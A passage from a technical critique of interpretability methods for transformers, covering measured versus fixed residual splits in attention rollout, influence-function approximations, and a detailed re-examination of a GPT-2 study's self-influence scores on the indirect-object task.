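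| Vector lengths with the actual residual | 77.7% | 80.4% |
| The same, with layer normalisation | 81.2% | 83.8% |

The fixed split overestimates some shares and underestimates others. It can never give a share below 50%, but the measured shares in BERT ranged from about 39% to 99%.

These measured shares also depend on a definition, so the table alone can't prove the first three rows wrong. For a stronger argument, suppose we multiply the first layer's attention output by a number β and gradually reduce β to zero. At zero, nothing arrives from other positions, so the own share must be 100%. But the layer computes its attention weights before this multiplication, so the weights don't change, and neither do the shares from raw attention and rollout. A faithful measure of own-token share must pass this check, as Kobayashi and colleagues' decomposition and ALTI do. The first position in a model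 with a causal mask also has a known share of 100%, but this is a weaker test because raw attention gets it right too.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* disputes the high measured shares for a different reason. The vector in the residual connection already contains context from earlier layers, so counting all of it as the position's own understates how much the model mixes. This is a fair objection to reading 81% as the original token's share. Multiplying the measurements across layers addresses it, provided each layer's split is right.

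### Fixed and measured splits

Modarressi and colleagues tested how much the split matters. They took versions of BERT trained to classify texts, which base their answer on a special first token called [CLS]. For each method they multiplied the layers together and read off how much each input token contributed to [CLS]. They then compared the resulting ranking with gradient × input, which multiplies the gradient of the model's answer by each token's embedding. These are the average rank correlations:

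| Scores and split | Sentiment | Inference | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, fixed half | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured split | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths, fixed half | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Vector lengths, measured split | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

Measuring the split improved results on every task, for both kinds of score. On the sentiment task, attention weights with a fixed half-and-half split did even worse than attention weights with no residual, which scored −0.11.

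A plausible diagonal did not guarantee a high correlation, however. Adding BERT's first layer normalisation to the version with vector lengths and a measured split reduced its correlation on the sentiment task from 0.73 to −0.21, although in Kobayashi and colleagues' measurements the same addition had barely changed the average own share, from 77.7% to 81.2%. Modarressi and colleagues found that the largest weights in each BERT layer's second normalisation tend to counteract those in the first. Their full method, GlobEnc, includes both normalisations and reached a correlation of 0.77. It still omits the direct effect of the MLP.

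Newer evidence comes from decoders, which have a causal mask like GPT-2's. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, measure λ separately for each layer. If r is the incoming residual stream and a is the attention output, then

$$\lambda = \frac{\|r + a\| + \|a\| - \|r\|}{2\,\|r + a\|}$$

Suppose r has length 10 and a has length 2. If they point in the same direction, their sum has length 12 and λ is 4/24, or 0.17. If they are at right angles, λ is 0.11, and if they point in opposite directions, λ is 0. The simpler ratio of a's length to the sum of the two lengths is 0.17 in all three cases.

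Herasimchyk and colleagues used the measured split to predict how much each token in a 256-token text influences the next word. They tested ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters on three collections of text, and compared the predictions with the size of the gradient at each input token. The measured split was closer to the gradient than raw attention or the fixed half in all 30 comparisons. The error is the average distance the predicted influence would have to move along the text to match the gradient, as a fraction of the text's length. It was 0.62 for raw attention, 0.60 (about 150 positions) for the fixed half and 0.09 (about 23 positions) for the measured split.

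The fixed half does so badly because its effect compounds over many layers. Under a causal mask, influence can only stay where it is or move to an earlier token. If nearly half of it moves in each layer, almost all of it has reached the start of the text after 30 layers. Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout would favour early tokens in decoders, and they tested it only on encoders.

The comparison isolates the effect of the split well, since all three versions used the same attention matrices, but it doesn't show that the measured λ is the true one. The simpler ratio of lengths had an average error of 0.24 on one text collection, against 0.10 for the formula above, yet it did better on three of the ten models. The test also averages over many texts and covers only the last position, so a method could do well on it and still get the own share of "Mary" wrong in a particular sentence.

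Herasimchyk and colleagues also ran a version of the β experiment, multiplying every attention output in six models by 0.8 or 1.2. Before measuring the effect, they used the rollout to predict how influence would shift between the earliest and most recent tokens. The predicted direction was right in all 24 comparisons, although four of the measured shifts were too small to distinguish from zero. The shifts were generally smaller than predicted, probably because changing one layer's output alters the attention weights in later layers, which the prediction held fixed.

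### Is the gradient a fair reference?

Both sets of results use the gradient as the standard, but the gradient is itself an attribution method. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* raises this objection and notes that different versions of gradient attribution often disagree. Two methods can also agree because they share a flaw. Gradient attribution can score an important token too low where the output is locally flat, as with EAP, and another method that makes the same error will then look accurate.

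The same paper reports a case where gradients were misleading about layers. BERT had to fill in a word that agreed in number with another word in the sentence, such as "these" before "museums". Classifiers trained on BERT's representations were better at telling singular from plural in later layers. Gradient × input scored the deciding word highest in the earliest layers, and across layers its scores had a correlation of −0.96 with the classifiers' performance. The correlation for Value Zeroing was 0.65. This result doesn't refute the profile that Brunner and colleagues found, because these gradients run from the model's answer back to each layer, unlike those in Hidden Token Attribution. But it suggests checking any gradient-based layer profile against other evidence.

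One check that needs no gradients is to replace a token's embedding with zeros or a placeholder and measure how much the model's answer changes. Herasimchyk and colleagues repeated their comparison this way on one text collection. The average error was 0.64 for raw attention, 0.63 for the fixed half and 0.10 for the measured split, which again came closest in all ten models. The results from this method and from gradients differed by 0.06 on average, so little of the remaining error can be attributed to the split.

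This is a good defense of their result, but it doesn't defend every method that agrees with gradients. On the number-agreement task, GlobEnc's scores had a rank correlation of −0.01 with blank-out, compared with 0.17 for ALTI and 0.26 for Value Zeroing. On sentiment, GlobEnc's correlation with gradients had reached 0.77. The tasks differ, so the two GlobEnc figures aren't directly comparable, but a high correlation with gradients clearly doesn't guarantee a high correlation with blank-out.

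Blanking out a token makes the text unlike the model's usual input and changes how the remaining tokens attend to one another. If a name occurs twice, blanking out one copy may have little effect because the other is still there. The main limitation is that blanking out measures a token's effect on the final answer. It can support the overall pattern of influence that a method computes, but it can't directly confirm that a token in the middle of the sentence still makes up, say, 14% of the representation at its own position after layer six.

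## Computing gradient self-influence layer by layer

Zhang and colleagues call their procedure the Self-Influence Circuit Analysis Framework, or SICAF. It has five steps:

1. Find a circuit with EAP, EAP-IG or EAP-IG-KL.
2. Keep the circuit's parameters in one layer and ignore the rest.
3. Compute the gradient of a token's loss with respect to these parameters.
4. Multiply the gradient by an approximate inverse of the Hessian.
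5. Multiply the result by the gradient again to get the score.

Repeating steps 2 to 5 for all twelve layers of GPT-2 small gives the token's layer profile. The description leaves several choices open, some of which can change a score by a factor of several or flip its sign.

### From a circuit to a set of parameters

Zhang and colleagues use a greedy search to keep between 30 and 1,000 edges. The weights belong to the heads and MLPs that the edges connect, not to the edges themselves, so a layer's parameters are presumably those of every head and MLP that the circuit includes in that layer. An MLP in GPT-2 small has about 4.7 million parameters and a head about 0.2 million, so a layer's parameter count depends mostly on whether the circuit includes its MLP.

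A small circuit can also leave a layer with no parameters. EAP's circuit with 100 edges has heads or MLPs in only six of the twelve layers. The other six have no gradient to compute, so the profile has gaps. Adding edges fills the gaps, but EAP ranked those edges as less important.

Scoring one layer at a time also ignores how the layers interact. Suppose two layers have one parameter each, and

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1} = \frac13 \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

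If the gradient is 1 in both layers, each layer alone scores 1²/2 = 0.5, but the two together score 0.67. If the second gradient is −1 instead, each layer still scores 0.5, but the two together score 2. A layer's score therefore measures how strongly the token would influence itself if training could change only that layer.

In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) measured how much this simplification worsens the predictions of influence functions. They trained small networks on images of handwritten digits, retrained them about 5,000 times per setting on random halves of the data, and checked how well influence functions predicted the results. Predictions got worse when they replaced the exact Hessian with K-FAC, a popular approximation that takes less compute. Ignoring the curvature between layers accounted for 9% of that decline in networks of depth one and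 26% at depth eight. With longer training, the figure at depth eight rose to 47%. None of these networks was a transformer, so the percentages may not carry over to GPT-2.

### Which loss, and which token

A language model has a loss only where it makes a prediction, so "the loss of a token" needs a definition. In *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, Klochkov and Liu (2024) treat text as pairs of a context and the next word. Under this definition, the loss for "Mary" in "When Mary and John" depends on how well the model predicts "Mary" after "When", and does not depend on the vector at the position of "Mary".

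One could instead use the loss for the following word, "and". The gradient then passes through the vector at "Mary", but it measures the model's error in predicting a conjunction.

A third option is to use the loss on the final answer and split its gradient by position. All positions share the same weights, so the gradient for a weight matrix is a sum with one term per position, and the term at "Mary" can serve as that token's gradient. This option seems to fit IOI best because its loss measures performance on the task. The loss should be the cross-entropy on the correct name (the negative log of its probability), because with the logit difference, the Gauss–Newton matrix, a common substitute for the Hessian, is zero, as H was in the toy model.

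The user must also decide whether to run the token in its sentence or alone. A token on its own has no next word, so the user has to supply a target. Zhang and colleagues define x only as "the tokens in the sample". In one sentence they scored, the name "Amy" occurs twice, and its two scores match to three decimals in each of the twelve layers. In context, the second "Amy" has a different position embedding and more words before it, so its gradient should differ. They may therefore have scored each distinct word once, perhaps outside its sentence.

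### Inverting the Hessian with a series

For a layer with one MLP, the Hessian has about 22 trillion entries, far too many to compute and invert. The usual workaround is to compute only products of the Hessian with a vector v, by taking the dot product of the gradient with v and differentiating the result with respect to the parameters. In the toy model, the gradient is (wh − t)h. Multiplying by v and differentiating with respect to w gives h²v = 4v, which is Hv.

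Repeated products of this kind are enough to approximate the inverse, because

$$H^{-1} v = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} (I - H)^i \, v$$

Each term is the previous term minus H times the previous term. If H is a single number, this is a geometric series, and it converges only if 1 − H lies between −1 and 1, so H must lie between 0 and 2. If H is a matrix, every eigenvalue must lie between 0 and 2. Each eigenvalue is the curvature along one of the matrix's principal directions.

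The toy model has H = 4, so the series fails. Its terms are 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, while the true inverse is 0.25. The remedy is to multiply H by a small number c before summing, then multiply the sum by c:

$$H^{-1} = c\,(cH)^{-1} = c \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} (I - cH)^i$$

With c = 0.2, cH is 0.8 and the series converges quickly:

| Terms | Sum with H = 4 | Sum with cH = 0.8 | The same, times c |
|---|---|---|---|
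| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −2 | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.24 | 0.248 |
| 4 | −20 | 1.248 | 0.2496 |
| Limit | none | 1.25 | 0.25 |

*Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025) applies the same remedy by dividing the matrix by a number larger than its largest eigenvalue. Language models need a much larger divisor than the toy model. Klochkov and Liu estimated the largest eigenvalue of the Gauss–Newton matrix at about 780 for OPT (1.3 billion parameters) and about 5,600 for Mistral (7 billion). A single layer's largest eigenvalue can't exceed that of the whole model, but it can be far above 2.

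### Errors in scale and sign

The final multiplication by c is easy to forget. In the toy model with a target of 5, the gradient is −6 and the correct score is 36 × 0.25 = 9. Without the factor c, the score would be 36 × 1.25 = 45.

Zhang and colleagues give the correct expression, c(cH)⁻¹, in their method section, but their printed Algorithm 1 replaces H with cH whenever the norm of H exceeds 1 and never multiplies by c afterwards. A program that followed the algorithm literally would inflate the scores by a factor of 1/c in the layers where H is rescaled and leave them correct in the others. If all tokens in a layer share the same H and c, the error multiplies all their scores by the same factor, so the ranking of tokens within the layer would stay the same but the layer profiles would change. If the program computes a separate H for each token, c could also vary between tokens, and the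 rankings could be wrong.

LiSSA, a common algorithm that computes the series from random samples of data, needs the same correction. Zhu and Cangelosi note that its standard form converges to the inverse divided by the step size, which corresponds to c. Klochkov and Liu include the factor from the start by replacing the current estimate u with u − c(Hu − v) at each step.

A missing factor c can be caught by multiplying the result by H, which should give v. Hong and colleagues use the same check to measure the error of an approximate inverse. In the toy model, H is 4 and v is −6. The correct result is −1.5, and 4 × −1.5 = −6. Without the factor c, the result is −7.5, and the product is −30.

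The sign of the published scores is also unexplained. The minus sign in Zhang and colleagues' formula would make the toy model's score −9, yet the scores in their tables are positive. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that the sign depends on whether one calculates the effect of giving an example more weight or of removing it. Zhang and colleagues may also have just dropped the minus sign.

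Another problem is that the paper's formula for the Hessian–vector product differentiates with respect to the tokens, x, instead of the parameters. In the toy model, differentiating the loss twice with respect to the activation h gives w² = 1 instead of h² = 4, and the score becomes 36. In GPT-2, the mismatch would normally stop the program, since a token's embedding has 768 numbers and a layer has millions of parameters. The x may therefore be a misprint. Alternatively, both the gradient and the Hessian may use the token embeddings, in which case the program would run but measure a different quantity.

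Code would settle these questions, but Zhang and colleagues do not appear to have released any, and the paper's publication record lists none.

### Choosing the curvature matrix

The series does not converge for any positive c if H has a negative eigenvalue, as the exact Hessian of a neural network often does. The Gauss–Newton matrix avoids this by keeping the curvature that comes from the loss and dropping the curvature that comes from the network itself.

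Suppose a model's output is w², with w = 1 and a target of 5. The squared loss ½(w² − 5)² has gradient g = −8 and exact second derivative H = 4 − 8 = −4. The 4 is the Gauss–Newton part, and the −8 comes from the curvature of w². The self-influence score gᵀH⁻¹g is −16 with the exact Hessian and +16 with Gauss–Newton.

The part of the Hessian that Gauss–Newton drops is proportional to the model's error, so it matters less as the model fits its data better. Hong and colleagues found that switching to Gauss–Newton caused 72% of the total loss in prediction quality after 10 passes through the data, but only 5% after 1,000.

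The eigenvalues of the Gauss–Newton matrix G can't be negative, but many are zero or close to it. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) follows standard practice and inverts G + λI, where λ is a small positive number called the damping constant.

The user also has to choose which data to compute the matrix from. Koh and Liang average over the training set. Zhang and colleagues, in Algorithm 1, compute the Hessian from the sample being scored. The toy model does this too, which is why its score reduced to the squared error, and the same happens in every layer. If a layer's parameters affect a single output y, the gradient is (y − t)j, where j lists the derivatives of y with respect to the parameters, and the Gauss–Newton matrix is jjᵀ. This matrix has no inverse if there are two or more parameters, but the scaled series still converges because the gradient points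 along j. The length of j cancels, so the score is (y − t)².

GPT-2 has many outputs, but a similar cancellation occurs when the loss covers one predicted word and each layer's parameters can move the final vector in any direction. Every layer then gets the same score if the user computes the Gauss–Newton matrix from a single prediction, without damping and with enough terms.

Damping makes the profile uneven. Suppose the error is 3, λ is 1, and three layers have one parameter each, with output derivatives of 0.5, 2 and 4 with respect to those parameters. The undamped score is 9 in all three layers, but the damped scores are 1.8, 7.2 and 8.5. A damped profile can thus rise just because the output is more sensitive to the weights of some layers.

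Stopping the series early has a similar effect, since directions with low curvature converge slowly. With c = 0.2 and an eigenvalue of 0.1, ten terms recover 18% of the true inverse and 100 terms recover 87%. If an eigenvalue is zero and there is no damping, the sum keeps growing as terms are added. For λ = 5, Klochkov and Liu recommend at least 500 steps for OPT and 2,000 for Mistral. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) introduced a method that, according to Hong and colleagues, needs fewer steps because it starts from a good approximation that takes little compute. Zhang and colleagues give neither a damping constant nor a number of terms in their method section or algorithm.

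Klochkov and Liu proved that when the program estimates H from a fresh random sample at each step, LiSSA can fail to converge if the samples are too small, even with a suitable c. For the three language models they examined, they recommended a minimum of 30 to 200 tokens per sample, so one ordinary passage of text is enough.

### What makes a score large

For a linear layer, the size of the plain score g·g comes from just two numbers. Suppose the layer multiplies an activation vector a by a weight matrix W, and let δ, the error signal, be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. For one token, the gradient with respect to W is the outer product δaᵀ, whose entries are all the products of an entry of δ with an entry of a. Its squared norm is therefore

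$$\|\delta a^\top\|^2 = \sum_{i,j} \delta_i^2 a_j^2 = \|\delta\|^2 \, \|a\|^2$$

If δ = (3, 4) and a = (1, 2), the gradient has the entries 3, 6, 4 and 8. Their squares add up to 125, which is 25 × 5.

At the output layer, the error signal has a simple exact form. Ran, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution*, write the gradient at position t as

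$$\nabla_{W} \ell_t = r_t h_t^\top, \qquad r_t = p_t - \mathbf{1}_{y_t}$$

Here $h_t$ is the final hidden vector, $p_t$ is the vector of predicted probabilities, and $\mathbf{1}_{y_t}$ has a 1 for the correct word and 0 for all others. With $r_t = p_t - \mathbf{1}_{y_t}$, the self-influence $g \cdot g$ is $\|r_t\|^2\|h_t\|^2$. Suppose the model gives the three words in its vocabulary probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the first word is correct, $r_t$ is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and its squared norm is 0.14. If the third word is correct, $r_t$ is (0.7, 0.2, −0.9) and its squared norm is 1.34. The hidden vector is the same in both cases, so the second score is almost ten times the first. The squared norm of $r_t$ is close to 0 when the model is confident and right, and close to 2 when it is confident and wrong.

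This formula is a convenient test of whether a program computes gradients correctly, although SICAF's twelve layers don't include the output matrix. GPT-2 also uses that matrix for its input embeddings, so the test must count only the gradient from its use at the output.

For a whole sentence, Ran and colleagues add up the outer products over all positions. Squaring this sum multiplies each position's outer product by itself and by every other position's. A sentence with 12 predictions has 12 terms that pair a position with itself and 132 that pair two different positions, so the sentence's self-influence isn't the sum of its tokens' scores.

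The inverse Hessian changes the two factors but need not remove them. K-FAC assumes that activations and error signals are independent and keeps a separate matrix for each: A, the average of aaᵀ over the data, and S, the average of δδᵀ. Without damping, the score for one token becomes

$$g^\top H^{-1} g \approx \left(a^\top A^{-1} a\right)\left(\delta^\top S^{-1} \delta\right)$$

Each factor is now large when the token's activation or error is unusual for the data, not merely when that vector is long. The score also depends on the number of parameters. The average of aᵀA⁻¹a over the data that define A is the number of entries in a, and the corresponding average for δ is the number of entries in δ. The first matrix of an MLP in GPT-2 small has 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, while a head's query matrix has 768 inputs and 64 outputs. The MLP matrix would therefore have an average score 48 times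 as high, regardless of the text.

Two rescaling methods used to compare different examples don't help with self-influence, because they make the influence of anything on itself equal to 1. Sindlinger and colleagues rescale each gradient to length 1, which keeps large gradients from dominating. Klochkov and Liu similarly divide the influence between two texts by the square root of the product of their self-influences.

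### How stable the estimates are

Self-influence would be of little use if retraining the same model reordered all the scores. Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova (2023), in *Make Every Example Count*, tested this with LongT5, a model for long texts, which they fine-tuned twice to answer questions. They ranked the training examples by self-influence each time, using either the first two or the last two layers of the encoder and decoder. These are the rank correlations between the two runs:

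| Difference between the runs | First layers | Last layers |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size, data order and random seed | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Model size (220 or 770 million parameters) | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Type of attention | 0.59 | 0.29 |

The last layers gave the most stable ranking when only the training details changed and the least stable when the model itself changed. The rank correlations in the first row are still much higher than those found earlier for the influence of one example on another, which were below 0.07.

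A stable ranking can still fail to place real label errors near the top. Bejan and colleagues shuffled the labels of 10% of the examples, and 94% of the resulting errors appeared in the top 30% of the ranking. But among 205 examples that experts had checked by hand, none of those with naturally occurring label errors appeared in the top 20%. These rankings also cover whole training examples, so they don't show how stable a single token's layer profile would be.

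Research on larger language models has focused on influence between examples, where the inverse Hessian is a known weak point. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used approximations to apply influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. Li, Zhao and colleagues reported poor results on two models with 7 billion parameters in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). In one test, they fine-tuned Llama 2 on 20 harmful examples mixed with 230 harmless ones, and asked which training examples had caused its harmful answers. LiSSA identified a harmful example as the most influential 0.3% of the time, while a method that compared the model's internal representations did so 97.7% of the time.

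Li and colleagues blame this partly on errors in the approximate inverse. They argue that if most eigenvalues of H are close to zero, the damped inverse is close to I/λ, so the influence score is little more than a product of gradients. Their results fit this explanation, because LiSSA and a method with no Hessian usually scored within a percentage point of each other. But the argument doesn't cover the part of a gradient that lies in the few directions with high curvature, and the experiments don't show whether a more accurate inverse would have done better.

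Hong and colleagues found that lower error in the inverse consistently went with better predictions in their small networks. Sindlinger and colleagues provide evidence from models closer to the one in SICAF. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contain a particular grammatical pattern, and checked whether influence functions picked out those sentences as the source of what the model had learned. K-FAC did best on all four patterns, and the method with no curvature correction was consistently the weakest. But even K-FAC was far from reliable. For one pattern, the agreement of words like "himself" with their subject, at most 30% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the pattern, while a simple keyword search found it every time.

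## What the GPT-2 study did and reported

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know what steps GPT-2 small goes through when it completes an IOI sentence, and SICAF's last stage infers these steps from the layer profiles. The printed algorithm gives no formula for this stage, only an instruction to identify the significant contributions in each layer. It includes no threshold or rule for deciding which contributions are significant.

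### The model and its circuits

Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-2 small on 1,000 IOI sentences. Wang and colleagues found that the model already rated the right name more likely than the other name 99.3% of the time, but gave it an average probability of only 49%, so fine-tuning could still raise that probability. Because gradient self-influence depends on the model's error, fine-tuning could have changed the scores considerably. Zhang and colleagues don't report how well the model did before or after.

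They also appear to have searched for circuits on the same sentences they used for fine-tuning. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark is stricter, because its private IOI test set uses names and objects that don't occur in the public data.

Zhang and colleagues used the graph that Hanna and colleagues had defined, which has 158 nodes and 32,491 edges. For each of EAP, EAP-IG and EAP-IG-KL, they built circuits of 17 sizes, from 30 edges (0.09% of the total) to 1,000 (3.1%). They chose the edges with a greedy search, which Hanna and colleagues had found gives more faithful circuits than taking the highest-scoring edges.

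With 100 edges, the three methods selected quite different parts of the model:

| Method | Attention heads | MLPs | Layers with at least one head or MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 7 | 5 | 6 of 12 |
| EAP-IG | 16 | 11 | 12 of 12 |
| EAP-IG-KL | 19 | 4 | 11 of 12 |

Wang and colleagues traced a circuit by hand and found three heads that copy the right name to the output, two in layer 9 and one in layer 10. EAP-IG-KL's circuit included all three at 100 edges, and EAP-IG's included them by 300. EAP's circuit still had only the layer 10 head at 1,000 edges. If the fine-tuned model relies on the same heads as the original, the two missing heads could help explain why EAP's circuits reproduced its behaviour so poorly.

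### How faithful the circuits were

Zhang and colleagues measured faithfulness by patching and used the normalised score (m − b′)/(b − b′). EAP-IG and EAP-IG-KL passed 0.8 at about 800 edges, or 2.5% of all edges. EAP peaked below 0.6.

The results are described more favourably in the paper's summary, according to which the three methods found circuits that contain 1–2% of the edges and recover at least 85% of the model's performance. But EAP did not reach 85% at any size tested, and for the other two methods, 800 edges is already more than 2% of the total. Hanna and colleagues had given the same two figures as a target, so the summary may repeat that target instead of a measured result. In Hanna and colleagues' experiments, the smallest circuits that reached 85% came from real patching or EAP-IG-KL, never from EAP or from EAP-IG with the task's usual loss.

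The result for EAP-IG is also better than the roughly 0.6 that Hanna and colleagues got on the original GPT-2 small with the same set-up. Fine-tuning is the obvious candidate explanation for the difference, though they don't test this.

Another possible explanation is the choice of corrupted sentence. The dataset has one version that uses a third name, as in Hanna and colleagues' work, and a harder version that repeats the other name. In the harder version, "Laura decided to give it to" becomes "Amy decided to give it to", which swaps the right answer. Zhang and colleagues don't specify which version they used for patching. A circuit with no preference between the two names scores about 0 with a third name, where b′ is close to zero, and about 0.5 with swapped names, where b′ is about −b.

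Mueller and colleagues warn against judging a method by a circuit of one size. They measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and compute the area under the curve. Zhang and colleagues' sizes cover only the lower part of this range. Within that part, however, EAP's best circuit is less faithful than the best circuits of the other two methods, so its last place at the top end doesn't depend on the choice of size.

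Although these circuits have few edges, they contain a large share of the model's parameters. EAP-IG and EAP-IG-KL levelled off at around 35% of the parameters, and EAP reached its maximum at close to 40%. The study used circuits partly to make the Hessian calculation tractable, but they reduce the number of parameters by less than a factor of three.

### The scores for Christina and Amy

Zhang and colleagues explain their interpretation with one example: "Then, Christina and Amy went to the restaurant. Amy gave a ring to". The right answer is "Christina". These are the scores under EAP, with the lowest and highest score of any token in each layer:

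| Layer | Lowest | Christina | Amy | gave | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.518 (the) | 1.834 | 0.906 | 0.553 | 1.834 (Christina) |
| 1 | 0.138 (the) | 0.289 | 0.233 | 0.240 | 0.289 (Christina) |
| 2 | 0.052 (Christina) | 0.052 | 0.055 | 0.062 | 0.062 (went, gave) |
| 3 | 0.098 (Christina, full stop) | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.110 | 0.112 (went, to) |
| 4 | 0.120 (Christina) | 0.120 | 0.123 | 0.137 | 0.141 (to) |
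| 5 | 0.123 (full stop) | 0.132 | 0.132 | 0.160 | 0.170 (to) |
| 6 | 0.160 (Christina) | 0.160 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.185 (gave) |
| 7 | 0.141 (Christina) | 0.141 | 0.147 | 0.167 | 0.169 (to) |
| 8 | 0.146 (Christina) | 0.146 | 0.149 | 0.187 | 0.196 (went) |
| 9 | 0.197 (Christina) | 0.197 | 0.205 | 0.227 | 0.227 (gave) |
| 10 | 0.240 (the) | 0.242 | 0.252 | 0.268 | 0.268 (gave) |
| 11 | 0.431 (Christina) | 0.431 | 0.438 | 0.499 | 0.501 (went) |

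Every token has much the same profile. The score starts high, falls to about 0.06 in layer 2, and then climbs, with a small dip around layer 7, to between 0.43 and 0.50 in layer 11. Only in layers 0 and 1 do the tokens differ much from one another. (The other two sentences with published scores have large peaks in layer 2 or layer 4.)

The published list stops at "gave", so it has no scores for "a", "ring" or the final "to". The missing score for "to" is unfortunate because the model predicts the answer at that position. According to Wang and colleagues, the name-copying heads also operate there.

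### The authors' interpretation

Zhang and colleagues infer three steps from the scores. The early layers identify the names, the middle layers interpret the verb "gave" and identify Amy as the giver, and the final layers combine this information to determine who receives the ring. They cite the high score of "Christina" in layer 0 as evidence for the first step, and the increased influence of "gave" and "Amy" in the final layers as evidence for the third. They also describe "Christina", "Amy" and "gave" as having consistently high scores.

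Layer 0 partly fits this description. The two names have the highest scores, and "Christina" scores twice as high as "Amy". But "gave" has the second-lowest score, just above "the".

From layer 2 on, the names no longer score high. "Christina" has the lowest score, or ties for it, in eight of these ten layers and the second-lowest in the other two. "Amy" is among the four lowest of the eleven distinct tokens in every layer except layer 10. In layer 11 the two names have the two lowest scores in the sentence, even though the final layers are where the model is supposed to settle on "Christina". This weakens one possible explanation, that the scores fall because the model has finished identifying the names by layer 2.

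"Amy" rises from 0.055 in layer 2 to 0.438 in layer 11, an eightfold increase, but the comma rises slightly more, from 0.056 to 0.469. Since the comma shows a similar increase, the rise for "Amy" is not evidence that the model is using "Amy" to work out the answer.

The case for "gave" is better, since it is among the four highest-scoring tokens in every layer from layer 1 on. But "went" and "to" both score slightly higher than "gave" in layers 4, 5 and 7, and neither word identifies who is giving the ring. If the score of "gave" in the middle layers shows that the model is interpreting the act of giving, the score of "went" should show that it is interpreting the trip to the restaurant at least as much.

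Using these circuits to study the verb is also a problem. The clean and corrupted sentences both contain "gave", so the attribution methods should give a low score to an edge that only carries information about the verb. Such an edge may well affect the model's output, but the search isn't designed to find it.

Wang and colleagues reached a different account by intervening on the model. In the circuit they traced, the model excludes the repeated name and outputs the other one without using the verb. Their experiments can't rule out a role for the verb, because the researchers deliberately kept the grammatical information when they switched heads off. The experiments do support the idea that the answer forms late, since the heads that copy the name are in layers 9 and 10. This evidence comes from patching those heads, and the self-influence scores add little to it.

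### Does an even profile mean multi-step reasoning?

Zhang and colleagues also compare the three attribution methods. They describe EAP's self-influence as concentrated in the final layers, which they associate with quick decisions. They describe the profiles of EAP-IG and especially EAP-IG-KL as more balanced, which they take as a sign of gradual, multi-step reasoning.

For the sentence about Christina and Amy, the published scores show almost no such difference. Adding up the scores of all the listed tokens and dividing the layers into three groups gives these shares of each method's total:

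| Layers | EAP | EAP-IG | EAP-IG-KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 40% | 40% | 39% |
| 4–7 | 21% | 20% | 20% |
| 8–11 | 39% | 40% | 41% |

EAP has the largest share in the middle layers and the smallest in the final ones, though the differences are tiny. In layers 4, 7, 10 and 11, the three methods give every token the same score to three decimals, so self-influence in layer 11 can't be what distinguishes EAP from the other two methods here. The methods do clearly differ in how many nodes they select in each layer, at least with 100 edges, but that is a difference between the circuits that can be seen without computing self-influence.

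Even a large difference between the profiles would be hard to interpret as a difference in reasoning, because all three methods analyse the same calculation, performed by the same fine-tuned model on the same sentence. If EAP's profile suggested a quick decision and EAP-IG's suggested several steps, at least one would be misleading about the model. Zhang and colleagues recommend EAP for tasks that need immediate decisions and EAP-IG-KL for tasks that need complex reasoning, as if the choice of method affected the model's calculation.

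### The missing test and the stated limits

Zhang and colleagues measured faithfulness by patching and computed self-influence separately. They did not test whether self-influence predicts faithfulness by checking whether circuits with a particular kind of self-influence profile were more faithful.

The published numbers allow only a rough comparison between faithfulness and self-influence. EAP's best faithfulness was below 0.6 and EAP-IG-KL's was above 0.8, yet the two methods' self-influence scores for the Christina sentence agree to within 0.002 in six of the twelve layers (4 and 7 to 11). The largest gaps are in the early layers. In layer 0, the average score is 0.78 under EAP and 0.60 under EAP-IG-KL, while in layer 2 it is 0.06 under EAP and 0.12 under EAP-IG-KL. Either gap might be related to faithfulness, but three methods and one model are far too few to tell. Zhang and colleagues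 also don't specify how many edges were in the circuits used for the self-influence scores, so it is unclear which circuits to compare.

The SICAF authors acknowledge three limits. They studied mainly GPT-2, and the method may need adapting for larger models or other architectures. They used a single task, IOI, and leave open whether the findings apply to others. Self-influence also takes a lot of compute, which could make it hard to scale. The first two limits apply less to finding circuits than to scoring them. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang and colleagues, who include all three SICAF authors, tested circuit finding on six datasets and on GPT-2 models up to the largest, GPT-2 XL, but did not compute self-influence for those circuits.

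## Reading a peak in an early or middle layer

Zhang and colleagues published scores for two more sentences. In one, Danielle and Andrew have "a lot of fun" at the office, and the model has to complete "Andrew gave a computer to". In the other, Anthony and Jose get a drink at a restaurant, and the model has to complete "Jose decided to give it to". Unlike the Christina sentence, both have a large peak in a single layer. If a high score meant that the model was doing something important with a token, these peaks would show where it does so. A quick test is to look at a word that plays no obvious part in finding the answer.

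### The same peak in every word

The word "the" occurs once in each published list. These are its scores in all three sentences:

| Layer | Christina, EAP | Danielle, EAP | Anthony, EAP | Christina, EAP-IG | Danielle, EAP-IG | Anthony, EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.518 | 0.590 | 0.486 | 0.393 | 0.395 | 0.365 |
| 1 | 0.138 | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.187 | 0.160 | 0.171 |
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.055 | 0.052 | 0.122 | **2.486** | **2.370** |
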